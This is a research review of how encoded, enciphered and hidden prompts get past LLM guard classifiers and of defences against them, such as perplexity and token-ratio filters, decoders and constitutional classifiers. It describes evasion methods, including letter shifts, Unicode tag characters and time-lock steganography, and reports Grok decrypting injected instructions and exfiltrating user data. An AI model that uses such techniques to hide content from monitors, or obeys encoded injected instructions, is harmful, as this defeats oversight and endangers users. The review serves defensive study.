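Probes can also mislead. Zhang and colleagues tried to use them to explain why models stopped distinguishing harmful from harmless requests written in homoglyphs, but withdrew the attempt. One fault was that they tested a probe on the same requests they had trained it on, so it had learned to recognise individual requests. Probes for 14 of 15 encodings also passed a standard significance test, but only two did better than probes on encodings that the model demonstrably could not read. Request length alone separated the harmful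 set from the harmless one with an AUROC of about 65%. Such cues may be why He and colleagues' probe scored 60% rather than 50% on unreadable text, but they cannot explain the rise to 98.85% after fine-tuning, because the text stayed the same.

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested whether a model's activity before it writes anything can predict that a jailbreak will succeed. They applied 35 jailbreak methods, including leetspeak, to 300 harmful requests on five open models. Probes trained on this activity predicted success with at least 70% accuracy on every model and over 80% on three, compared with 50% for guessing. When they held one method out of the training data and tested the probe on it, average accuracy was typically below 70% and often no better than guessing. Mistral's model was the exception, and they note that it had no specific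 safety fine-tuning.

Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks work through different internal mechanisms, though they allow that their probes may have missed a shared one. For encoded prompts, the result is mainly a reason not to expect one explanation to cover every jailbreak. It provides little evidence about whether Base64 and Morse code work in the same way, because the most successful method on each of the five models was a role-play, a dictated opening or a request for an encyclopedia article. They also used the probes to alter the models' activity directly, which made the models more or less likely to comply. But they did this with plain requests, so the experiment does not show what causes a model to answer an encoded one.

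### Remedies that follow from each explanation

If overload is the main problem, a model needs more computation before it answers. Requiring it to reason first would provide this. Rivasseau recommends this as the simplest defence, but notes that some customers may not want to pay for the extra text. Another option is to leave the judgement of harm to a separate safeguard, which Wei and colleagues say should be about as sophisticated as the model it protects. Larger models might also help, since handling a given code would take up less of their capacity.

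Wei and colleagues doubt that scale alone will help with the other two problems. A larger model trained on the same objective still has to balance refusing requests against following instructions. They suggest that resolving this conflict may require teaching human values from pretraining onwards, not just in a later stage. A larger model can also read more kinds of input, so refusal training has to cover more.

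Mismatched generalisation implies that developers should widen the refusal training data, but how much they need to add depends on whether training on some forms of request carries over to others. In one discouraging early case, Claude v1.3 had apparently been trained against harmful role-play, and every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried on it failed. It even refused a harmless question in the same format. Yet for each of their 32 harmful requests, at least one of their other attacks worked. If every code needed its own training data, developers could never cover them all.

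Rivasseau suggests avoiding the list of codes by training models to treat any attempt at covert communication as suspect. A model could then refuse without decoding the message. The Llama results show how a crude version of this might block harmless requests, since a model that refuses anything announced as encoded also refuses people who want help with a puzzle or a programming exercise.

To measure carry-over directly, researchers could train a model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones in some codes, then test it on both kinds of request in other codes. The closest results are less direct. Zhang and colleagues followed Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each training stage. They measured the harm gap, which is the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones.

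| Stage of training | Harm gap, plain English | Harm gap, homoglyphs |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on sample answers | 55 points | 20 points |
| Training on preferences between answers | 79 points | 29 points |
| Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers | 80 points | 46 points |

Between the first stage and the last, the gap grew by 25 points in plain English and by 26 in homoglyphs, so the improvement extended to text in unusual characters, and the difference between the two hardly changed. However, the training did not use enciphered data, and the improvement came from the model refusing fewer harmless requests. Refusals of harmful requests in homoglyphs started at 99% and ended at 94%, so there was almost no room for an increase that would show whether refusal training carries over.

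Detection has carried over to new ciphers better than refusal training has. The detector that Youstra and colleagues built for fine-tuning attacks caught ciphers it had not been trained on, and a probe from He and colleagues worked on ciphers without being trained on any. If models already represent the harm in messages they can decode, developers may not need training examples in every code, only enough variety for a model to learn to refuse based on a message's meaning rather than its appearance.

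## Why filters miss what the model can read

A model that recognises the harm in an encoded prompt may still answer it, so many operators add guard classifiers that check messages separately. A guard may miss the harm because it is a weaker model than the one it protects and cannot read the encoded text. Even a capable guard may miss it if it does not have time to decode the text, if its tokenizer splits the text differently from the main model's, or if it checks the text before a later step turns it into English.

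### Capability parity

In 2023, Wei and colleagues argued that a safeguard may have to be as sophisticated as the model it protects. If the model can read a form of text that the safeguard cannot, an attacker can write requests in that form, and the safeguard can't reliably judge them. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to decode the Base64 requests that GPT-4 sometimes answered, so a filter built on it would have had little chance of identifying their content.

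They expected the problem to grow, because more capable models can read and write subtler obfuscations that even human reviewers would struggle to check without help. Models can also devise the obfuscation themselves. When Wei and colleagues had models obfuscate requests however they chose, Claude v1.3 used Base64 and GPT-4 used leetspeak in Spanish, which an operator listing suspicious codes in advance is unlikely to think of.

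This is an argument that a guard needs to match the model's capabilities. Matching them may not be enough, because a guard that can read a message may still not do so.

### Guarding Claude against random codes

Huang and colleagues tested the parity argument in their study of bijection learning, in which the prompt teaches the model a random code. They put an input guard and an output guard around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each a language model instructed to look for unsafe content in the conversation. The code replaced 16 letters with two-digit numbers, as in their main attack on this model. Both guards received the whole conversation, including the examples that taught the code, so they had the same material to learn from as the target.

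The attacker had six tries at each harmful request in HarmBench. Without guards, the attack succeeded on 73.8% of the requests. The researchers also sent 100 harmless requests in the same kind of code, once each.

| Model used as guard | Attack success rate | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | – |
| GPT-4o mini | about 65% | 12% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | near 0% | 96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 64% | 0% |

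Neither of the weaker guards seems to have read the code well. Haiku stopped almost every attack, but it was in effect blocking the code itself. GPT-4o mini removed about an eighth of the attack's successes and blocked about an eighth of the harmless requests, which looks a lot like guessing. The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-4o mini because a harmful request counted as stopped only if the guard blocked every successful try at it. Both failures fit the parity argument, since both models, as targets, had been most vulnerable to simpler codes.

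The Sonnet guard's results are harder to explain. The guard blocked no harmless requests, so it was not reacting to the code alone, but it lowered the success rate by only 10 percentage points. Huang and colleagues had expected parity to help much more.

The way Huang and colleagues counted may be part of the explanation. Suppose three of the six tries at a request would have succeeded, and the guard has a 50% chance of stopping each of those. At least one still gets through with probability 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, so a guard that catches half of the harmful exchanges barely changes the total. Another likely cause is that the guards did not work through the code. They were modelled on Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta that normally gives its verdict straight away. If the Sonnet guard did the same, it could decode the text but had no room to write out the decoding.

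Even this modest protection was expensive. Every call to Sonnet became three, which tripled the cost of running the system.

### Able to decode, but not in time

In *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting*, Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2025) distinguish a gap in capability from a gap in resources. To tell them apart, they propose giving the guard unlimited time. If it still cannot decode the input, it lacks the capability; otherwise, the problem was the time or memory that the operator allowed it.

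Their attack exploits the resource gap between the filter and the model. It takes an old jailbreak that providers may already have blocked, adds a harmful request, and encodes both. One version shifts every letter along the alphabet, so the model has to decode a long text letter by letter. The other replaces each letter with a description of its place in the alphabet, so "bread" begins "the second letter of the alphabet, the eighteenth letter of the alphabet", and even a short message becomes very long. For comparison, Meta's Prompt Guard 2 can take in only 512 tokens at a time.

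The researchers tested 14 openly available guards on 4,000 prompts of each kind, made from 100 harmful requests and 40 old jailbreaks. The table gives the average score for some of the guards, from 0 (harmless) to 1 (malicious).

| Guard | Parameters | Jailbreak in plain English | Shifted letters | Letters spelled out | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 86 million | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.05 s |
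| Prompt Guard 2 | 86 million | 0.98 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.28 s |
| PIGuard | 184 million | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.01 s |
| YuFeng-XGuard, instant | 8 billion | 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.07 s |
| YuFeng-XGuard, reasoning | 8 billion | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.58 s |
| Qwen3, reasoning | 32 billion | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 1.46 s |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 s |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 3.49 s |

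Each guard has its own threshold for blocking, so the scores are only roughly comparable. Still, every guard here gave high scores to the old jailbreaks in plain English, and most gave low scores to the same jailbreaks when they were encoded.

Prompt Guard 1, one of the smallest models in the test, is an exception. It gave both encodings high scores in a twentieth of a second, which is too fast for letter-by-letter decoding. It gave plain harmful requests with no jailbreak an average score of only 0.41, so Fairoze and colleagues conclude that it detects the style of a jailbreak rather than harm. It probably also reacts to strange-looking text. The encoded prompts in this test were all harmful, so we can't tell from the scores whether it would also block harmless encoded text, such as cryptography homework.

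DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 provide the best evidence for a resource gap, because R1 is based on V3 but writes out its reasoning. V3 wrote an average of 23 tokens per prompt and missed the encoded attacks. R1 averaged about 2,400 tokens, wrote tens of thousands for the encoded attacks, and caught them. But reasoning did not improve the larger XGuard model's results, and Qwen3's scores stayed below 0.5 even when it reasoned. Extra time evidently helps only a guard able to use it, so the results point to gaps in both ability and resources.

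Fairoze and colleagues estimate that catching these attacks makes a guard between 3 and 70 times slower. The measured times are a rough guide at best. V3 ran faster than Prompt Guard 2, which has several thousand times fewer parameters, so the hardware must have differed.

They also tried the letter-shifting version by hand on four chat services, with 12 harmful requests each.

| Service and model | Plain request | With an old jailbreak, in plain English | With an old jailbreak, encoded |
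|---|---|---|---|
| Google Gemini (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| DeepSeek Chat (DeepSeek-R1) | 17% | 0% | 100% |
| Grok (Grok 3) | 17% | 92% | 100% |
| Mistral Le Chat (Magistral) | 50% | 92% | 92% |

On Gemini and DeepSeek, an old jailbreak always failed in plain text and always worked once encoded. On the other two services, it hardly needed encoding. The Gemini and DeepSeek results do not prove that the attack got past a filter, because the model's own refusal training may have blocked the plain version. The companies do not publish enough about their safeguards for an outsider to tell which one blocked it.

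Further tests on Gemini suggested a threshold in prompt length. Letter-shifting attacks mostly failed below 600 tokens and mostly succeeded above about 800, while the spelled-out version needed around 10,000. Fairoze and colleagues think the guard runs out of resources at that point. This is possible, but the prompts contained 60 different old jailbreaks, and the longer ones may have been more effective.

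### Different tokens and invisible characters

A guard and the model behind it often have different tokenizers, so they can receive different tokens for the same text. Suppose the model uses the toy tokenizer described earlier, which learned the merges r+e, b+re, a+d and bre+ad, in that order. The guard's tokenizer learned a+b first, then the same four merges. Both tokenizers turn "bread" into a single token.

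If a user types "abread", the model's tokenizer splits it into "a" and "bread", so the model still receives its usual token for bread. The guard's tokenizer merges "a" with "b" first, which prevents it from merging "b" with "re", and it produces "ab", "re" and "ad" instead.

A large language model can often recover a damaged word from context, as GPT-4 did with scrambled sentences, but a small classifier that has learned to react to particular tokens may not. TokenBreak, an attack made public in 2025, exploits this kind of mismatch. Developers choose a model's tokenizer before training, so an operator cannot simply swap it later, and guards built on the same base model are likely to share the weakness.

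Some character-level tricks exploit differences between what people see and what software receives. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes invisible characters, some of which have ordinary uses such as marking where a line may break. If someone puts one between each pair of letters in "bread", the word looks the same to a person, but a filter that searches for those five letters in a row won't find it. Unicode also has invisible "tag" characters that correspond to the ordinary Latin letters. A whole sentence written in them can sit in a document unnoticed by human readers, and a model may be able to read it if its tokenizer preserves those characters.

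Deleting invisible characters from the guard's copy of the text deals with only one of these cases. It puts "bread" back together, but it also erases the hidden sentence, so the guard cannot check it. If the model receives the original text, it still gets the hidden sentence.

These tricks alter the text much less than a cipher does, so even small models can often still read it, as in the earlier tests with invisible characters and lookalike letters. But a keyword filter treats a word with one lookalike letter as a different word.

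### Text that the assistant decrypts after the check

An assistant that can run programs can read text that no language model could decode by itself. *Zero-click Grok data theft*, published by the security company Adversa AI on 20 August 2026, describes an attack that exploits this ability in xAI's assistant Grok. The company placed instructions encrypted with AES, a strong standard cipher, on a web page, together with the key and a request to decrypt them.

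When a user asked Grok to summarise the page, any filter that checked the text received only the encrypted version. Grok then decrypted it in its code sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs, and followed the instructions, which made it send the user's name, rough location, subscription tier and prompts from the conversation to an outside server. The user did not click on anything and saw no warning.

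The filter had access to the key, which was on the same page, but it did not run the decryption. A language model can learn to decode Base64 or a letter shift without running code. Adversa AI argues that this is impossible with AES and that the model has to execute a program to recover the text. If so, a guard identical to the model inside Grok would also have missed the instructions unless it had a sandbox. Capability parity between filter and model therefore has to include the tools the model can use.

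The company used a related method on Google's Gemini, this time in a prompt typed by the user. Gemini produced content that it normally refuses to write, then encrypted its answer, so the output filter had nothing readable to check either. The data theft did not work on Gemini, whose code tool has no access to outside websites, according to The Register's *Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions*.

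Adversa AI thinks the encryption also helps because an assistant trusts the output of its own code more than a web page. That is plausible, but the company published no success rates and no comparison with the same instructions in plain English or Base64. It also sells a product meant to stop such attacks. The demonstration shows that the attack was possible, but gives little evidence of how often it worked or how much the encryption contributed.

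The vendors did little in public. Adversa AI reported the problem to xAI on 3 June 2026, directly and through its bug bounty programme. xAI acknowledged the report without giving a timeline for a fix, and did not answer further messages on 4 and 10 August. SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (2026) mentions only the lack of response. SpaceX, which acquired xAI earlier in 2026, did not respond to The Register. Grok was still leaking data when Ars Technica published *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) on 20 August.

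Adversa AI did not notify Google, whose disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks, but the attack still worked much less often on Gemini in August than in June. Adversa AI could not tell whether Google had changed the filters, the model or both.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

Operators could repair many of these gaps one at a time, with a stronger guard, more time or a sandbox. But in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that a good enough filter does not always exist. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is some language model, and some way of writing harmful prompts for it, that makes the harmful prompts indistinguishable from the innocent ones to any filter running much faster than the model.

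The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. The best-known kind, from 1996, asks for

r^(2^t) mod n,

the remainder when r, squared t times in a row, is divided by n. The number n is the product of two secret primes. Take n = 77, r = 3 and t = 6. Somebody who does not know the primes has to square six times, keeping the remainder each time, and gets 9, 4, 16, 25, 9 and finally 4.

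The puzzle's maker knows that 77 = 7 × 11 and can take a shortcut. The exponent, 2⁶ = 64, leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, so the maker can compute 3⁴ = 81 instead. Dividing 81 by 77 leaves 4, the same answer as the six squarings. The shortcut saves little here, but a real puzzle uses enormous primes, and its maker can set the number of squarings as high as they like. Cryptographers assume that nobody can skip the squarings without knowing the primes, or speed them up much by running many computers in parallel.

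The attack in the proof then goes as follows:

1. The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution of a time-lock puzzle as the key.
2. The attacker hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in an innocent-looking prompt.
3. The model extracts the puzzle, solves it, decrypts the request and carries it out.
4. The filter has too little time to solve the puzzle, so it sees only an ordinary prompt.

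The hiding in step 2 works because a language model makes random choices when it writes. Suppose a program writes innocent questions by choosing between "can" (0) and "could" (1), "bake" (0) and "make" (1), and "bread" (0) and "rolls" (1). An attacker who wants to hide the bits 101 uses them to make the choices and gets "Could you bake rolls?" Anyone who knows how the program works can read the bits back from the words.

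Encrypted data looks random, so these questions follow the same pattern as ones written with real coin tosses. The innocent source needs variety because a program that can produce only one question can't hide data in its choice of question. Ball and colleagues also handle choices that are not equally likely by saving the unused part of each random draw for later words.

The hidden prompt in the proof is disguised much better than any code discussed so far, because nothing in its appearance would alert a fast filter. Base64 and AES text look unusual enough for a filter to flag even if it can't read them.

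However, Ball and colleagues proved only that some model of this kind exists. They built one for the proof, with the steps for extracting and solving the puzzle written into it, and they accept that its behaviour may look contrived. The theorem doesn't imply that an ordinary chatbot looks for puzzles in the word choices of a question about rolls. An assistant with a code sandbox could do the arithmetic, as Grok's decryption suggests, but someone would have to tell it to, and that instruction would be visible.

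The limit on the filter's running time also matters, because a filter given as much time as the model can solve the puzzle. Ball and colleagues respond that such a filter would defeat the purpose, because the operator could use it in place of the model and would also have to ensure the filter was safe. This argument is less persuasive when the operator already trusts the model for most requests and only wants a second check on a few.

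Two further theorems apply even to filters more powerful than the model. If the model shares a secret key with the attacker, or has a public key that attackers can use, no filter that runs in polynomial time (the usual theoretical standard for feasible computation) can spot the harmful prompts. These results need weaker cryptographic assumptions than time-lock puzzles do, but they require a model that cooperates with the attacker. The nearest real case is probably the version of GPT-4 that Halawi and colleagues fine-tuned on a private cipher, although its encoded prompts looked like gibberish rather than innocent questions.

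Ball and colleagues also consider filters that rewrite a prompt instead of rejecting it. They connect this case to watermarks, hidden statistical marks that identify text as a model's work. If a watermark can survive a certain kind of editing, an attacker can hide a harmful request that survives the same editing.

They conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. This follows from the theorems as a claim about guarantees for every possible model, but an operator cannot use it to predict how many attacks a given filter will miss on a given chatbot. The theorems do not cover safeguards that use the model's internal activity, such as the probes that detected harm in enciphered conversations, because these can access what the model has already decoded.

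Fairoze and colleagues present their letter-shifting attack as a practical version of the main theorem, and describe the weakness as a consequence of the design rather than a bug that developers can patch. But they acknowledge that the attack has no formal connection to the proof. A letter shift has no guaranteed minimum solving time, and a short program can try all 25 shifts almost instantly. They answer that an attacker can always switch to another encoding. This is a fair point, but it differs from the theorem, which concerns a single scheme that stays hard to solve even when the filter's makers know exactly how it works.

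### Checking the answer instead

The main theorem concerns prompts. Ball and colleagues point out that filtering answers is trivial when it is easy to tell whether an answer is harmful, however the attacker disguised the question. Instructions for making a weapon, for example, are usually easy to recognise.

They prove a separate impossibility result for answers whose harm is hard to judge, such as a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. In the proof, a malicious model hides a time-lock puzzle in its answers, and the harm appears only once the puzzle is solved out in the world. No efficient filter can distinguish these answers from safe ones, even if it runs for longer than the model. The result concerns an untrustworthy model, so it applies less to a user who sends an encoded request for information that a reviewer would immediately recognise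 as harmful.

There is some evidence that checking answers helps in practice. ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI resisted the attack that worked on Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Le Chat. Fairoze and colleagues often saw the first three begin to write harmful content and then remove it, which suggests an output filter, but they give no success rates for these services.

An output filter still fails if it cannot read an encoded answer, and it has to cover everything the user can see. Some of the partial successes on Grok and Le Chat came from harmful details in the model's displayed reasoning, sometimes when the final answer was a refusal.

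## Methods for detecting and blocking encoded prompts

A program can often detect and block an encoded prompt without knowing the code, by measuring how the text differs from ordinary writing. An operator can also turn the text back into English before a safeguard checks it, or train the safeguard on disguised requests. Most published results for these methods come from codes that the defenders picked, so the results are weaker evidence about new codes and about attackers who know how the defence works.

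### Perplexity filters

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of n tokens, w₁ to wₙ, *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) gives the formula

PPL = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)),

where P is the probability that the model assigns to each token after processing the earlier ones. If a text has two tokens, and the model gives one a probability of 1/10 and the other 1/1,000, the perplexity is √(10 × 1,000) = 100. A perplexity filter blocks any prompt that scores above a threshold.

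An early study, *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), considered two versions of the perplexity filter, mainly for detecting optimised suffixes, which are gibberish. One version scores the whole prompt, and the other scores short stretches of it, so that a strange passage is not missed in a long ordinary text. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that a perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable tokens, but not against one that produces readable text. The filter can run with almost no extra computation, because a model can calculate the probabilities while it processes the prompt.

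Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, which has little to do with what the text means. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives scores from GPT-2, an old model: 137 for "This film is good", 237 for "This film is bad" and 1,045 for "This film is goodd". The typo raised the score far more than reversing the meaning did. Source code, web addresses and mathematics can also score high, as *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* notes. Attackers have also developed jailbreaks with low perplexity.

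Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *DecipherGuard*, compared a perplexity filter with their own defence on jailbreak prompts of ten kinds. They set the threshold at 106, using a method meant to keep false alarms to around 1%. The filter blocked only 29% of the jailbreaks. They also report a combined score,

score = √(block rate × (1 − false alarm rate)),

which was 0.458 for this filter. That implies that it flagged about 27% of the 2,000 harmless prompts in the test. Short prompts may be part of the reason, since a model has little context for predicting them. GPT-2's score for "This film is good" is already above 106.

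### Characters per token

*Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) proposes detecting encoded prompts by dividing the number of characters in a text by the number of tokens. Encoding lowers this ratio because it breaks the text into shorter tokens. The operator must tokenize every prompt anyway, so the only added computation is the division.

For GPT-4o's tokenizer, the best threshold was 2.92 characters per token. The examples below assume that each English word is one token, the Base64 string splits into two-character tokens, and the line of code splits into five tokens.

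| Text | Characters | Tokens | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I bake bread? | 20 | 6 | 3.3 | passes |
| SG93IGRvIEkgYmFrZSBicmVhZD8= | 28 | 14 | 2.0 | flagged |
| How do I bake umbrella? | 23 | 6 | 3.8 | passes |
| Can I eat it? | 13 | 5 | 2.6 | flagged |
| x = a[i] | 8 | 5 | 1.6 | flagged |

Zychlinski and Kainan took about 20,000 English prompts from seven public datasets and rewrote each in Base64, binary digits, leetspeak, reversed text and a Caesar cipher with a shift of three. The ratio separated each encoding from plain English with 99.1% to 99.8% accuracy across four tokenizers. They report that it can detect encoded prompts as short as about three tokens.

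Perplexity scores from three small models did not separate the same groups clearly. One reason may be that some encoded text is easy to predict. On binary text, even a model that assigns equal probability to 0 and 1 at every digit has a perplexity of about 2, which is lower than for ordinary English.

Zychlinski and Kainan tuned each threshold on the same texts and encodings they used to test accuracy, so their figures do not measure performance on unseen codes. The filter should still catch many other letter ciphers, because a tokenizer will break any text with rare letter combinations into short pieces.

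The filter's accuracy in use also depends on how common encoded prompts are. The test set had five encoded texts for every plain one, while real traffic is mostly plain. Suppose one message in 1,000 is encoded, and the filter catches every encoded message but also flags 0.4% of ordinary ones. It would then flag about four ordinary messages for every encoded one, even though it classifies 99.6% of all messages correctly.

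### Codes made of ordinary words

If a user and a model agree that "umbrella" means bread, "How do I bake umbrella?" has a higher ratio than the original question because "umbrella" is a longer word. This filter therefore scores it as less suspicious than the plain English version. The attack by Fairoze and colleagues that spells out each letter also passes the filter. "The second letter of the alphabet" has 33 characters and six common words, so its ratio is about 5.5, and the constant repetition makes the text easy to predict. Riddles pass for similar reasons.

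An attacker can find such a code without sending any messages to the service. Many tokenizers are public, so the attacker can calculate the ratio locally and adjust the prompt until it passes the filter. Zychlinski and Kainan did not test the filter against this attack.

Harmless text can fail the test. "Can I eat it?" falls below all four of their thresholds because its words are short, as does source code because it is full of symbols and one-letter names. To catch a short encoded passage within a longer prompt, they suggest applying the filter to a moving window of, say, five tokens. This gives each prompt many chances to fail, and an ordinary run of short words could be enough to fail it.

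Ordinary text in other scripts, such as Chinese and Arabic, can also look encoded. The ratio is low for Chinese because a single character can carry as much meaning as an English word. Zychlinski and Kainan propose also running GPT-2's tokenizer, which often splits a character from another script into several meaningless tokens, so that the three characters of 你好吗 ("How are you?") become six. If the decoded tokens contain more characters than the prompt, the prompt is probably in another script and the operator can exempt it from the test. Zychlinski and Kainan do not address encoded text in those scripts.

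This remedy is unlikely to help someone writing in Zulu, which uses Latin letters. A tokenizer trained on little Zulu text splits Zulu words into fragments, much as it would enciphered text, and the second check then detects no unusual script.

### Restoring the text before checking it

An operator can try to undo the disguise in strange text instead of blocking it. The simplest way is Unicode normalisation, which replaces some characters with standard equivalents. One common form turns mathematical bold letters into plain ones, which removes a disguise that Zhang and colleagues tested. It does not change a Cyrillic а, because that is a real letter in another alphabet, so catching lookalikes requires a separate table. Normalisation takes almost no computing time, but it can change the meaning of harmless text, for example by turning x² into x2. Replacing every Cyrillic lookalike would also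 corrupt ordinary Russian.

Paraphrasing uses another language model to rewrite the prompt before the main model receives it. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* tested this method in the hope that rewriting would preserve ordinary instructions but break an adversarial suffix, which depends on an exact string of tokens. On two small open models, paraphrasing lowered the success rate of such attacks to nearly the rate without a suffix. However, the paraphraser copied one adversarial prompt exactly.

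An encoded prompt is less fragile than an adversarial suffix because its message can survive rewriting. A paraphraser that decodes Base64 would give the guard model readable English, while one that copies the string would leave the attack intact. Paraphrasing can also degrade ordinary prompts, so the study describes it as most realistic when used only on prompts that a detector has already flagged.

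DecipherGuard decodes specific codes and then passes the result to Meta's Llama Guard. Yang and colleagues developed it while working with the toll-road company Transurban on a customer-service chatbot. It processes each prompt in this order:

1. A program tries to decode the prompt from Base64.
2. If that fails, a language detector checks whether the prompt is in Zulu, and if so Google Translate turns it into English.
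3. Otherwise, the program tries the possible Caesar shifts and uses the language detector to find one that produces English.
4. Llama Guard classifies the resulting text.

They also fine-tuned Llama Guard on 940 jailbreak prompts by adding a small set of new weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. These are the shares of jailbreak prompts that each system blocked:

| Attack | Llama Guard | DecipherGuard |
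|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 2.6% | 98.7% |
| Caesar cipher | 4.8% | 84.9% |
| Zulu | 32.7% | 76.3% |
| All ten attacks | 57.5% | 94.1% |

Base64 decoding added 0.2 milliseconds to a check that otherwise took 333 milliseconds, and trying the Caesar shifts added 37 milliseconds. The reported delay for Zulu was 0.5 milliseconds, but this is a median over all prompts, most of which were never sent to Google Translate, so it is probably too low for prompts that need translating.

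Decoding contributed less to the overall result than the table suggests. Decoding alone raised the share of blocked jailbreaks from 58% to 76%, but fine-tuning alone raised it to 92%. Because the ten attacks made up equal parts of the test, the fine-tuned guard must have blocked at least 74% of the encoded and translated prompts to reach 92%, even if it blocked every prompt from the other seven attacks.

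The fine-tuned model detected the attacks without a decoder, probably because it had learned to block the codes themselves. Its fine-tuning data contained examples of each attack, all labelled unsafe. Yang and colleagues' scores imply a false alarm rate of about 1%, but the harmless prompts in the test were ordinary instructions, so this rate does not measure how often the model blocks harmless questions in Zulu or Base64.

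The tests of DecipherGuard covered only codes that it was designed to decode and that its fine-tuning data contained. A decoder can try all 25 letter shifts of a Caesar cipher, but not every possible substitution alphabet. The published procedure also tries to decode the prompt as a whole, so an attacker might get past the decoder by encoding only one phrase of an English sentence in Base64 or by applying two codes in succession.

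### Classifiers trained on disguised requests

A guard trained on prompts disguised in many ways may recognise some disguises that nobody has programmed it to decode. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained guards for Anthropic's Claude models this way in *Constitutional Classifiers*. The constitution in the title is a list of plain-language rules that describes permitted and forbidden content. For example, it might allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

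A language model without refusal training first writes questions and answers for every category on the list. The researchers then use programs and other models to translate and paraphrase them, rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and combine these changes. Each altered example keeps its original label, so nobody has to label it again. If the cooking chatbot's rules forbid "How do I bake bread?", its French translation is also labeled forbidden. The researchers then fine-tune a language model to classify these examples and a pool of ordinary harmless text. Classifiers trained with more kinds of transformation generally detected more attacks.

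The system has separate classifiers for inputs and outputs. After each token of an answer, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Stopping cannot be undone, so the later part of training uses the highest estimate so far:

score after token t = max(p₁, p₂, …, pₜ).

In an automated test, harmful information got out before the system stopped the answer in about 1.2% of attempts.

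The input classifier's instructions also require it to flag completely unintelligible text and any conversation in which a user tries to teach the model a cipher, a new language or another form of encryption, whatever the hidden message contains. The classifier should therefore flag a bijection learning prompt, which teaches the model a random alphabet, even if it cannot decode the request. Attackers can generate endless codes, and this approach does not depend on recognizing each one, but it also applies to harmless codes.

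Sharma and colleagues gave a prototype model guarded by a classifier to 405 invited testers, of whom about 183 were active. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten of their questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. None described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gave. One had seemed to, but it exploited a bug that let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer.

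The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, so its robustness is weak evidence of how robust a usable system could be. A second version, which covered only chemical weapons, used smaller models and more harmless training data. In automated tests with held-out jailbreaks, attacks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and less than 5% with them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on a sample of 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and required 23.7% more compute.

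The held-out set contained 5,681 attempts using jailbreaks and transformations that were not used to augment the training data, so this is better evidence about new disguises than Yang and colleagues or Zychlinski and Kainan provide. But the overall success rate does not show how many of these attempts used a new code. It also does not show whether the classifiers flagged coded prompts for their meaning or merely for being in code.

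### Attackers who could adapt

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack its classifiers for a week. The blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The most successful strategies included using ciphers and encodings to get past the output classifier and replacing dangerous words with innocent ones.

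These attackers had some unrealistic advantages. They learned from an automatic grader when an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker without expertise would struggle to judge. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged during the demonstration, although it could have updated them as attacks appeared. Even so, the demonstration shows that determined people could still use encodings against a guard trained on disguised text.

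The programmer Willison (2025) objected to the focus on universal jailbreaks because a jailbreak that gets answers to only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues argue that making a weapon takes many steps, so an attacker who gets incomplete help at each step is very unlikely to complete them all. Their calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that a mistake at any step ruins the whole attempt. The argument is reasonable for complex weapons, but it offers little reassurance about harms that need only one good answer.

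### Judging the question and answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that Anthropic found in its own testing of the design with separate classifiers. Attackers could scatter the pieces of a request across a long harmless text, such as a computer program, and have the model reassemble them. They could also have the model disguise its answer. For example, if a user has established that "umbrella" means bread, an output classifier given only advice on how long to leave an umbrella in the oven cannot detect that the advice is about bread.

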